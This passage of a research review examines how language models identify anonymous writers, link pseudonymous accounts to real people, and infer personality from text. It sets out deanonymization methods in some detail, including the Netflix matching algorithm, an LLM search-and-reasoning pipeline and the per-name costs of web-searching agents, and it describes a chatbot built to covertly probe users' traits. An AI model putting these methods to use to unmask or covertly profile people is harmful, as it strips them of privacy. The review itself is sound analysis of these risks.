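Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people whose familiarity it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, given one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one it didn't, the model's familiarity rating ranked the identified account higher 89% of the time, while posting activity did so 78% of the time. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 still did better on the ones it rated familiar. Academic standing was a poor predictor of whether Fable 5.2 could identify an ICML reviewer. Its success correlated at 0.11 with the reviewer's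 citations and at 0.31 with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of web text.

One model's familiarity ratings also predicted another model's success at naming writers. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 56% of stories by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and under 1% of the rest. This suggests that the ratings reflect something about the writers, most likely how much of their work is available to train on, and not just a model's tendency to rate people as familiar when it often guesses their names. The experiment can't prove that the amount of available work is the cause, because people with a large online presence may also have more distinctive voices.

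Familiarity with an author isn't enough to identify them either. Opus 5.5 rated all six contributors of private reviews as familiar but failed to identify the author of 59% of their texts. It identified the author of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior contributors and 23% of those by the other four.

Reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning text a model may generate before it answers, matters most for accounts that are only slightly familiar to the model. On a smaller set of Reddit comments, Fable 5.2's accuracy on these accounts rose from 8% at low effort to 44% at the maximum. It named about 90% of the accounts that were very familiar to it at every level of effort. Among accounts it rated as unfamiliar, it named 8% at maximum effort and none at lower levels. The slightly familiar group had only 19 accounts, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on accounts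 of this kind. The model has probably stored something about these people but needs several attempts to retrieve it. If so, the main results, which used default settings, understate what a determined user could get from the same models.

### Style and subject matter

A model can recognize a writer by style or subject matter, and the easiest clue is a reference to the writer's own work. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of those reviewers and 17% of the rest. This gap overstates how much a self-citation helps, partly because most of the AI-written reviews are in the second group. Without a self-citation, Gemini 4 Argon named 13% of reviewers, or 25% when the AI-written reviews are excluded, compared with 76% with a self-citation. Another reason is that reviewers with relevant work to cite are probably better known. Still, most of the reviewers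 the models named hadn't cited themselves.

Subject matter can be strong evidence of authorship even without a self-citation. For the 34 recent papers described earlier, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 12% from topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. So about two-thirds of the improvement came with a single paragraph, which mostly adds a precise statement of the problem and the approach. The full text added about eight more papers, but even that gain could come from content, such as which earlier work the authors discuss, or from the change of question, since the model was asked who wrote the paper only in the full-text version.

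For journal reviews, knowing the topic helped much less. Given the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer correctly 2% of the time, which makes sense because dozens of specialists could have reviewed any given paper. Given the review itself, it was right 28% of the time. The review contains the reviewer's phrasing as well as their objections, favorite methods and reading, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the phrasing from that of the rest.

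The best evidence that style helps identify a writer comes from Desai and colleagues, who had a model rewrite texts to disguise their style but preserve their meaning. Accuracy fell in nearly every case but remained well above zero, so style and content both seem to contribute. The jiu-jitsu test instead used a subject that little online connected to the writer. Besides punctuation habits, though, the text included a preference for winning slowly on points and a remark about what true mastery is, and someone who reasons that way about wrestling may reason the same way in a blog post about software. Stylometry traditionally treats such things as content, but for a language model there may be no clear line between content and style.

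### Whether the explanations are real

When a model names an author, it can also give reasons, which often cite specific clues in the text. For a story by Joyce Carol Oates in *The New Yorker*, Fable 5.2 cited sentences without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. It gave the combination of syntax and theme as the deciding factor.

Piper thinks the models invent the reasons they give for naming an author. Claude said it named her as the film reviewer because effective altruists, a movement she is associated with, famously love the film. She doubts that they do. ChatGPT said her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. She thinks the models pick up on tics that neither they nor she can perceive, then make up an explanation. People do this too. Someone who recognizes a friend's voice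 on the phone would struggle to say how they knew.

Desai and colleagues found the explanations better supported and more consistent than Piper's examples would suggest. Gemini 4 Argon used Google Search to check factual claims from four models' explanations of 2,000 ICML reviews, and judged 96% of the claims it could assess to be supported. When Opus 5.5 or Argon explained the same text several times, the evidence it cited overlapped heavily (an F1 score of about 0.93), though it was less consistent about which piece was decisive (0.73 to 0.79). The overlap between the two models was almost as high.

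Fable 5.2 was more likely to name the right reviewer when its explanation mentioned the reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less likely when it focused on the layout of the review (a correlation of −0.36). The explanation therefore gives readers some evidence about whether to believe the answer.

None of this shows that the stated reasons produced the answer. A model can consistently give a true reason, such as "The reviewer cites work on kernel methods," even if it chose the name because of how the reviewer uses commas. Two models may agree because they found the same clues or because they learned the same idea of what a good explanation sounds like. A review full of technical detail also probably makes its writer easier to identify while giving the model more to cite, which would be enough to create the correlation. Testing the explanations would require removing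 the clues a model cites as decisive from one copy of the text, removing an equal amount of other material from a second copy, and seeing which change stops the model from naming the author. The rewriting test does something similar for style as a whole, but it doesn't check individual explanations.

Piper's examples don't settle whether models have access to their reasons either. They show that some explanations are bad, but a model could be padding some real reasons with nonsense. For now, it seems safest to treat an explanation as a list of leads to check.

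### People who publish little

The near-zero scores for unfamiliar writers are partly reassuring. The nurse in the earlier example, whose only writing is messages to friends, is in no danger of being named this way.

But the test gives credit only for the exact name, so it doesn't measure how close a wrong answer came. When Opus 4.7 failed to identify Piper's friend, it named two people from the same small chat group. A test like this one would have recorded an ordinary miss, though the guess would have been very informative to a colleague or relative who already had a dozen suspects in mind. The test also makes the model rely on memory alone, whereas an investigator can supply candidates, writing samples or a search engine.

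Few of the people in the test were really private, either. The test used published authors, academic reviewers and people who write long comments in forums. Claude helped select the forums, most of which were about programming, science or scholarship. Even the "inactive" Reddit users had been inactive in only one forum for one year, and could have written a great deal elsewhere.

This also limits what the confidence figures mean. Fable 5.2's 87% precision comes from a sample with many recognizable writers. About 3.4% of all its answers on public texts were wrong names given with a confidence of 25% or more. If an employer pasted in 1,000 anonymous reviews by former staff whose writing the model had never read, and it made confident mistakes at the same rate, it would give about 34 names with that level of confidence, all of them wrong. The real rate could be lower, because the model may give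 lower confidence for writers it doesn't recognize, or higher, because there is no right name for it to find. Measuring it would take a large set of texts by people who have published almost nothing.

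## Tests of matching pseudonymous accounts to people

The nurse in the earlier example has published nothing, so no model could name her from memory. But suppose she posts on a forum under a pseudonym, and over three years mentions her town, her specialty, a half-marathon and the year her child was born. If her hospital's website and a running club's results page list most of these facts beside her real name, someone who compares those pages with her posts can work out who she is, even if her style isn't distinctive and no model saw her posts in training.

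Matching accounts to people requires two sources that describe the same person, whereas the blind tests required a model that had already learned about the writer in training. Matching therefore threatens a different group of people, those who have disclosed a lot about themselves but written little that a model would have memorized.

### Eight film ratings

The best-known matching attack is older than language models. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. Netflix assured subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, even if they knew all their own ratings and the dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's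 ratings and dates could reliably find that subscriber's record.

Their program compares what the attacker knows about a person with every record in the data. A record scores points for each film whose rating and date are close to the known ones. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program accepts the top record only if its score beats the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match.

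Narayanan and Shmatikov found that an attacker who knew eight films from each Netflix record could single out 99% of the records, even with two of the films wrong and the dates known only to within two weeks. Two films, with dates to within three days, were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker needed about 3 more bits of information, compared with 19 bits without knowing any films. The researchers also matched some known users of the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films publicly, to their Netflix records, which revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

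Netflix had released records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so most people an attacker might look for weren't in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested what happens when the target is missing by deleting the target's record and running the program again. With high probability, it correctly reported no match.

### From ratings to ordinary posts

The Netflix attack worked because the data came as a table of films, ratings and dates. Most of what people disclose online is in sentences, and converting those into data a program could compare used to take a skilled investigator. Lermen and colleagues automated this work with language models, in four stages. First, a model extracts facts such as profession, city and hobbies from a person's posts. The system then uses embeddings to search for accounts with similar facts. Next, a model reasons about the closest candidates and picks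 one or none. Finally, the system gives each proposed match a calibrated score, so that an attacker can discard the weak ones.

One test used 987 LinkedIn profiles to search for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, after a model had removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts. The table shows how many accounts each method found.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
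|---|---|---|
| Netflix attack, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning made the most difference at 99% precision. Embeddings are good at finding similar people but bad at showing whether the closest match is correct. Two programmers in the same city may have nearly identical embeddings, but a model that reads both summaries could detect that one graduated ten years before the other.

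Comparing against the 0.1% in the first row overstates how much language models improve the matching itself. The adapted Netflix attack reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages and employers, which discarded most of what people had written. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the profiles but couldn't reliably separate those matches from the wrong ones. The comparison reflects both the extra information in free text and how well the models use it.

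The 45.1% recall is also less certain than it looks because it depends on very few errors. It represents 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so a couple of additional confident mistakes would force a stricter cutoff. Lermen and colleagues report only 33.0% recall at the same precision and with the same number of accounts in their analysis of pool size. Their two recall estimates at 90% precision, 54.2% and 55.2%, are much closer together.

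The web-searching agent that named 226 of 338 Hacker News users cost $1 to $4 per attempt. All the open-web experiments together cost less than $2,000 and produced 257 names that Lermen and colleagues judged correct, or under $8 per name. They say a human investigator could need hours for each person. They argue that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a lower cost.

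The agent did less well on two smaller groups from Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and misidentified 5. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a software careers forum for résumé advice, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly. Lermen and colleagues think the second group was harder because many of its members wrote about software in general, without mentioning their employers or projects.

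### How much people give away

Reddit's film forums make it possible to measure more directly how disclosure affects matching. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. They kept only the films each person discussed and the model's estimates of the ratings and dates.

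| Films mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| Everyone | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

These results are far below the 99% that Narayanan and Shmatikov reached with eight films, even though the pool is about fifty times smaller. Data quality is the most likely reason. Netflix had stored exact ratings and dates, and the attacker's knowledge came from the target's own record with some errors added. On Reddit, a model had to guess a rating from the tone of a comment, and people may discuss a film long after seeing it. The test also left out people whose two sets of posts had no films in common, whom this method could not have matched. However, few people online talk only about films, and a single mention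 of a job and a town might help more than several more reviews.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues split people's Reddit histories into an earlier and a later part and discarded a year of comments in between. Each part had at least 100 comments, on any subject. Among 10,000 candidates, the program matched 67.3% of people at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. An adapted Netflix attack, which compared only the forums where people had commented, matched 0.4% and 0.2% at the same precision levels.

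Much of that success came from an extra step in which a model ranked the proposed matches against one another by plausibility. Without it, recall at 99% precision was 20.3%. The step requires a large batch of targets, so it would help a company or government that wanted to link thousands of accounts, but not a stalker trying to link just one.

Larger pools made matching harder, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% among 1,000 accounts to 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these results:

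recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of accounts)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. Most of the added accounts probably belong to people in the wrong country or profession, who are easy to rule out. Extending the line gives 45% recall among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. The second figure is little more than a guess, because that pool is over a thousand times larger than any tested.

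### When there is no account to find

All these results depend on every person in the test having an account to find, and precision falls when few do. The LinkedIn result, for example, was 45.1% recall at 99% precision. In 1,000 searches that all have a match, the program would make 451 right guesses and about 4.6 wrong ones. If only 1 search in 100 had a match and the program still made 4.6 wrong guesses per 1,000 searches, it would find about 4.5 of the 10 real matches, and only about half of its guesses would be right. If 1 search in 10,000 had a match, about 1% would be right.

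The error rate might change when the right account is missing from the pool. When it is present, it is often chosen over the wrong ones, so removing it makes a wrong match more likely. But an attacker who expects few matches can require stronger evidence, which reduces the errors but misses more people.

Lermen and colleagues tested this with 5,000 Reddit users whose later comments were in the pool and 5,000 whose later comments were not. They left out the ranking step and calculated precision for different base rates:

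precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searches that have a match, and R is the recall. W is how often the program names the wrong account when a match exists, and F is how often it names any account when none exists. By their calculation, the program could find at least 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision even if only 1 search in 10,000 had a match. Precision is far higher than the 1% in the illustration mainly because the program is much more selective here.

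But 5,000 unmatched users are too few to establish 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. A million searches would then include 100 people with a match, of whom the program would find 9, so it could make only one false match in the whole million and keep 90% precision. A single false match among the 5,000 unmatched users would imply about 200 per million, so the calculation must rest on a cutoff at which the program made none. If the program's actual rate of false matches were 0.06%, it would still make none in a sample of 5,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would make about 600 false matches per million searches, and its precision would be about 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues note that such estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

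The evidence is stronger for less extreme cases. If 1 search in 100 has a match, even a false-match rate of 0.06% means that only about 60% of reported matches are correct. A cautious attacker could be right that often, but would miss around nine in ten of the people who could be found.

### People who are trying to hide

The people in the LinkedIn test weren't hiding who they were, which probably inflates recall. Lermen and colleagues respond that they expect the low rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary profiles, and that the method worked in several different settings.

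The first answer seems doubtful for people who disclose little. A vague profile fits many people, so a program should abstain more often, but Lermen and colleagues set their cutoffs using people whose identities they knew. An attacker looking for hidden accounts would have no known matches to check against. The second answer is of limited help because none of the settings with known matches included people who were trying to keep two identities separate.

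### Searching and remembering

Some of these successes may also depend on memorization. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though not on LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memorization can't fully explain the results, since more reasoning improved them. This is weak evidence, because more reasoning also helped models name only slightly familiar writers in the blind tests.

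In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran some models both with and without web access to separate the effect of search from that of memory. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work. For each person, they had a model write an invented interview about using AI at work, based on facts from web pages the person had linked to. Because a model wrote the interviews, the subjects' writing habits couldn't identify them. The researchers also removed names and other direct identifiers, and kept IAmA pages out of the search results.

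The five best systems named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% without web access. One of these, Kimi K3, often seemed to use the web to check a guess it already had. For 184 of the people it named correctly, it searched for the name before any result could have supplied it. When Wen and Li took away web access, it still named 81% of these people, but only 25% of another group whose names it had first searched for after seeing them in its results. The Gemini models and the stronger version of GPT-5.6 Terra relied much more on finding names through search.

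The main difficulty was finding the right page. The best system's searches turned up the person's name for only 53% of the interviews, but once the name appeared anywhere in the results, the systems identified the person 91% of the time. Professors were the easiest to identify. When only confident guesses are counted, the systems named an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's university, research area and publications together usually match only one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

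These percentages don't apply to the general public. Wen and Li built the interviews from facts already online, and their sample contained many journalists, filmmakers and company founders.

Matching is much less accurate when a text says little about its author. Zhang and Zhang had an agent identify the journalists who wrote news articles, which are mostly about other people. With only web search and the model's own knowledge, the agent included the right journalist in a list of 20 candidates for 1.2% of articles, and its final answer was never right. With a database of journalists' earlier work, the list included the right journalist for 78% of articles, but the agent ranked that journalist first for only 7.8% and in the top three for 15.6%.

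The agent did better with a single suspect. Given 500 of that person's articles, it had to pick out their work from a set of articles, half of which they had written. It reached an F1 score of 0.83, which fell to 0.36 with ten suspects. These experiments used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so a current agent would probably do better.

### Unmasking people whose names were secret

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. The participants hadn't publicly linked themselves to their interviews, which avoids one problem with the LinkedIn test. But outside researchers have no list of the correct names, so they can only judge how well a proposed person fits an interview.

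In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases the evidence pointed to a single author. Lermen and colleagues used an agent that proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. They checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right, while the other two conflicted with details in the interviews. The nine make up 27% of those 33 scientists, but 7% of all the scientists in the release.

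Two later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53 as identifiable, or 4.2%, including some where the evidence led to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Wen and Li counted 43, or 3.4%. They required the same person to come up in at least three of four runs, which eliminated 30 of the 73 interviews for which they had a named candidate.

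Repeated runs remove unstable guesses, but stable guesses can still be wrong, as some were in the blind test on Reddit comments. The true number of identifiable interviews could therefore be lower than 43. It could also be higher, because a stronger agent might find people these runs missed.

Journalists who try to unmask someone face the same difficulty. Skai.gr's *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργεί το δικαίωμα στην ανωνυμία* (2026), a Greek version of a *Washington Post* opinion piece by James Harkin, describes two cases with very different evidence. In one, a journalist from the investigative group Bellingcat ran a wanted photograph of Daniela Klette, a fugitive member of the Red Army Faction, through face-matching programs. The programs repeatedly pointed to a woman living in Berlin under another name, and German police announced Klette's arrest in February 2024. In the other, a *New York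 Times* investigation used AI techniques to argue that Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, was probably the British computer scientist Adam Back. Back denies it, and the identification remains unconfirmed.

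## Comparisons of inferred personality with questionnaires

A stranger might read a nurse's message about the rota and think she is sociable and a bit of a worrier, without knowing which nurse wrote it. Researchers test how good a model's impressions are by correlating its scores on each Big Five trait with the writers' questionnaire results.

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, compared personality ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the questionnaire scores of 1,000 Facebook users, who had each answered 100 items. The models read each user's last 200 status updates in batches of 20 and rated every batch from 1 to 5 on each trait. Peters and Matz averaged the ratings over the batches and over three repeats. The average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.29, about the same as earlier programs had reached after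 training on thousands of people's posts and test scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such training and saw no worked examples.

Later results range from no correlation at all to well above 0.29.

### Strong and weak results

The most favorable evidence comes from Wright and colleagues' study of streams of thought and video diaries, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. They had seven commercial models score the recordings and found that the scores matched participants' self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings typically do. Averaging the models' scores gave the best match. But the study had only a little over 160 participants, split between two samples. Even in a single sample of 160, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.52.

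The least favorable evidence comes from interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, and first-year students. Participants described the previous day, then talked about stressful and happy experiences. At least four papers analyze these interviews: *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) and *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026). All four use the same 518 participants whose questionnaires were complete, so together they count as one test of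 whether models can infer personality.

The highest correlation from simply asking a model was 0.27, for the single questionnaire item "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. In the newest of the four papers, GPT-5 mini's correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.16.

Facebook posts again gave intermediate results. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read two years of posts by 1,214 Italians. Correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The researchers controlled for age and sex, so the correlations weren't just due to the models recognizing young women, who made up much of the sample.

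### Why the results differ

How accurately a model infers personality depends heavily on the kind of text it reads. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) randomly assigned 566 Americans to exchange 15 messages with one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot. One was told to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that aim, another was told to get to know the user, and the third was an ordinary helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored the transcripts. The average correlation with a 60-item questionnaire was 0.44 for the chatbot probing for traits, 0.22 for the one getting to know the user and 0.12 for the assistant. The same model did all the scoring, so the difference came from the content of the conversations. Users found the probing chatbot as natural and pleasant as the one getting to know them.

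In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that writing questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones, because the answers contained more material relevant to that trait.

Ordinary chatbot use contains less of this material. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, further on labeled examples to sort people into three levels of each trait. It classified people correctly up to 61% of the time, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline when the chats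 concerned relationships or personal reflection, which comes to 48% if the baseline was one in three. These percentages don't convert neatly into correlations, and a current chatbot might infer more from the same histories than RoBERTa did.

Still, the interviews were personal and averaged nearly 3,000 words, so they should have been revealing. Part of the problem may be that Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words before giving the models the text. Standard lists of such words include "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not worry" becomes "worry". But this can't be the main explanation, because GPT-5 mini did no better when they later gave it the transcripts in conversational form. The subject matter may be a bigger problem, since someone describing a serious accident will probably sound distressed whether or not they are usually anxious.

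Longer text makes the inferences more accurate, up to a point. Correlations between inferred and questionnaire scores were near zero when only the first 100 words of an interview were used, and reached about 0.2 for the traits inferred best at 1,000 words. Using the full transcript was no better. Peters and Matz likewise found that inferences from status updates gained most of their accuracy well before the 200th update.

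Changing the prompt has made less difference than one might expect. Telling models to reason step by step barely changed the interview results. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025) found that predicting questionnaire items and computing traits from them worked better than asking for the traits directly. Wright and colleagues also had their models answer the questionnaire as each person would. Zhu and colleagues also predicted individual items, but got correlations between −0.18 and 0.27.

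No trait is reliably the easiest to infer. Conscientiousness was the easiest to infer from the interviews but the hardest from the ChatGPT histories, while openness was the easiest on Facebook. This is probably because people reveal different things in each setting.

### Averaging and measurement error

Models sometimes give the same text different scores. Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise, and it helps more when the model is noisier. Marengo and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. Gemini's single scores for conscientiousness already had a reliability of about 0.90, where 1 means identical scores every time, so averaging could raise their correlation with the questionnaire by only about 5%. GPT-4o's reliability was as low as 0.64, which allows a gain of about 20%, but that would only raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24.

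Averaging different models' scores can cancel some of their individual errors, but not the errors they share. Across both years of posts, GPT-4o's and Gemini's extraversion scores correlated at 0.83 with each other, but their combined score correlated at only 0.27 with the questionnaire. The two models evidently made similar inferences from the posts, and those inferences matched people's self-reports only weakly.

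The questionnaires contain noise as well. Marengo and colleagues used a questionnaire with just two items per trait, and the two items often disagreed. Psychologists estimate how well a model would match a noise-free questionnaire with a standard correction:

corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of the questionnaire)

Correcting for the questionnaire's reliability raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.48 for openness (reliability 0.42) and from 0.24 to 0.42 for agreeableness (reliability 0.32). These corrections are probably too large, because the reliability figures measure how well the two items agree, and designers of very short questionnaires often choose items that cover different sides of a trait.

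The correction also does little to improve the weakest results. The interview study used a ten-item questionnaire with similar problems, but correcting GPT-5 mini's best correlation raises it only from 0.16 to 0.19.

### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose we want to know only whether the nurse is more or less extraverted than the typical person. A coin flip would be right half the time. If both the model's scores and the questionnaire's follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the chance that the model puts her on the right side of the median is:

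1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

The formula can be derived by treating two scores with correlation *r* as the positions of a single random point along two directions, separated by an angle θ whose cosine is *r*. The scores fall on opposite sides of their medians when the point lies in either of two wedges of angle θ. Together the wedges take up θ/π of the circle, so the scores fall on the same side with probability 1 − θ/π, which is the formula.

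| Text | Source | Average *r* | Right side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, scored by GPT-5 mini | Zhu and colleagues | 0.01 | 50% |
| Chats with an ordinary assistant | Peters and colleagues | 0.12 | 54% |
| Chats with a friendly chatbot | Peters and colleagues | 0.22 | 57% |
| Two years of Facebook posts | Marengo and colleagues | 0.25 | 58% |
| 200 Facebook updates | Peters and Matz | 0.29 | 59% |
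| Chats with a probing chatbot | Peters and colleagues | 0.44 | 65% |

If the model's scores correlate with the questionnaire at 0.3, the two place about 60% of people on the same side of average. At 0.5, they do so for 67%. The model does better on people it scores as extreme, but not by much. At a correlation of 0.3, someone the model scores two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) still has about a one in four chance of being below average on the questionnaire.

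That level of accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to hire someone. An advertiser or propagandist with a million targets could still find it useful, because they would sort about 97,000 more people correctly than by flipping a coin. Desmarais reports that Cögendez and colleagues also consider the danger small for an individual but serious at large scale.

### Doing better than the average answer

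In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues) tested whether models do better than guessing that everyone is typical. The researchers had GPT-4 and three small open models answer a 60-item questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, based on an average of 867 words of the user's posts. For comparison, they also had the models answer without any posts, and drew scores at random from the distribution in a large population.

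On openness, GPT-4's average error on a five-point scale was 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them, compared with 0.68 for random draws. Two of the small models did better than GPT-4 without seeing any posts, with an error of 0.47. Across all the models and traits, the posts sometimes reduced the error, sometimes made no difference and sometimes increased it.

Random draws are also a weak baseline, because guessing the average for everyone gives errors about 30% smaller when scores follow a normal distribution. Judging by the spread of openness scores among these 125 people, always guessing their average would have given an error of about 0.49, and GPT-4 did no better than that after reading their posts.

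Its errors were also uneven, averaging about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter, as would happen if it rated nearly everyone as open. On most traits, the models were most accurate for people near the middle and rated people with unusual scores as closer to the middle than they were.

This doesn't contradict the correlations of about 0.3 from other Facebook studies. At best, a correlation of 0.3 shrinks the typical error by only 5% compared with guessing the average, so the gain can easily be cancelled if the models' scores are slightly too high, too low or too spread out. The test may also slightly understate the models' accuracy, because the users' own scores appear to come from a different questionnaire than the one the models answered.

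GPT-4 was more than three years old by then, and GPT-5 mini is a small model. Both are much weaker than the models that identified so many writers in the blind tests, and stronger models may also judge personality better. But Yang and Li's weak result for GPT-5.4 on agreeableness suggests that newer models don't necessarily judge it well.

### Confidence and flattering scores

A model could make up for low accuracy by indicating which of its judgments to trust. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 1 with each score. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, report that the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Fable 5.2's confidence when naming authors was much more informative, perhaps because recognizing a name produces a different internal signal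 from guessing at a temperament. Repeating the question does little to identify the reliable judgments. In the interview study, repeated runs agreed closely with one another but only weakly with the participants.

The direction of the models' bias varied between studies. In the interviews, models gave far too many high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. In Yang and Li's workplace recordings, GPT-5.4 rated even self-described disagreeable people as agreeable. Developers train chatbots to be pleasant, which might lead them to rate people too favorably, and these two results seem to support that explanation. But in Facebook studies by Peters and Matz and by Marengo and colleagues, models scored people lower on both traits than people scored themselves.

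The setting may explain this better than flattery does. People tend to be polite to an interviewer or a workplace trainer, but complain and joke among friends. The interview participants also rated their own agreeableness unusually low, at an average of 2.6 out of 5, compared with a median of 3.75 among the Facebook users studied by Di Cursi and colleagues. A model that rated the participants as typical would have overrated them.

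Models also make different errors for different groups. In Peters and Matz's sample, women rated themselves as more neurotic than men did, but the models' scores showed no such difference. The models rated women as more conscientious, extraverted and open than men, although the questionnaires showed no significant gap on those traits. The correlations between inferred and questionnaire scores were similar for women and men, so the models ranked people within each gender about equally well. The errors would distort comparisons between a man's score and a woman's.

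### Friends, strangers and trained classifiers

Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings at 0.30 on average, about the same as the models' scores did. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 0.07 to 0.50, and the friends answered only ten items. The result suggests that GPT-4 matched users' self-ratings roughly as well as a Facebook friend did, but it can't show which was better.

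*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan article about Wright and colleagues' results, makes the stronger claim that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. It also acknowledges that the study didn't test the models against friends or family, so the comparison must rest on typical figures from other research, with different people, questionnaires and kinds of acquaintance.

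A model that has only read someone's posts is in the position of a stranger. Strangers can also judge personality better than chance. Peters and Matz cite earlier studies in which people judged someone's personality from their bedroom, taste in music or social media profile.

Models usually infer personality better after training on people's questionnaire scores. Chawota and colleagues found that fine-tuned models matched self-reports best and models without fine-tuning matched them worst, though even the latter inferred some personality information. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews of 414 people and tested it on the other 104. Its estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, far higher than those of any model without fine-tuning. The correlation was slightly negative for openness. For extraversion,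 it was 0.39 in one training run and 0.17 in another with identical settings.

The 0.72 correlation may reflect differences between groups rather than insight into individuals. The interviews came from five separate studies, each with its own participants and questions, so a program could learn to tell firefighters from students and predict each group's average. A simpler program, trained on embeddings of 82 interviews, reached 0.58 for conscientiousness and did worse when trained on all 414. A cue that a program can learn from so few people is probably crude, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that the program's untuned settings may partly explain the worse result with more data. Computing the correlation within each group would help settle the question.

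### Whether self-report is the right standard

All these figures use people's descriptions of themselves as the correct answers. If the nurse considers herself calm but worries in every message, a model that calls her anxious scores lower, even if her friends would also call her anxious.

Chawota and colleagues' results suggest that much of the disagreement is between the text and the questionnaire. When they trained models to predict evaluations of the text instead of the writers' self-ratings, the average correlation was 0.83, so the models could learn to judge the text much as the evaluators did. But the text didn't fully match what the writers said about themselves, which would limit even a perfect reader.

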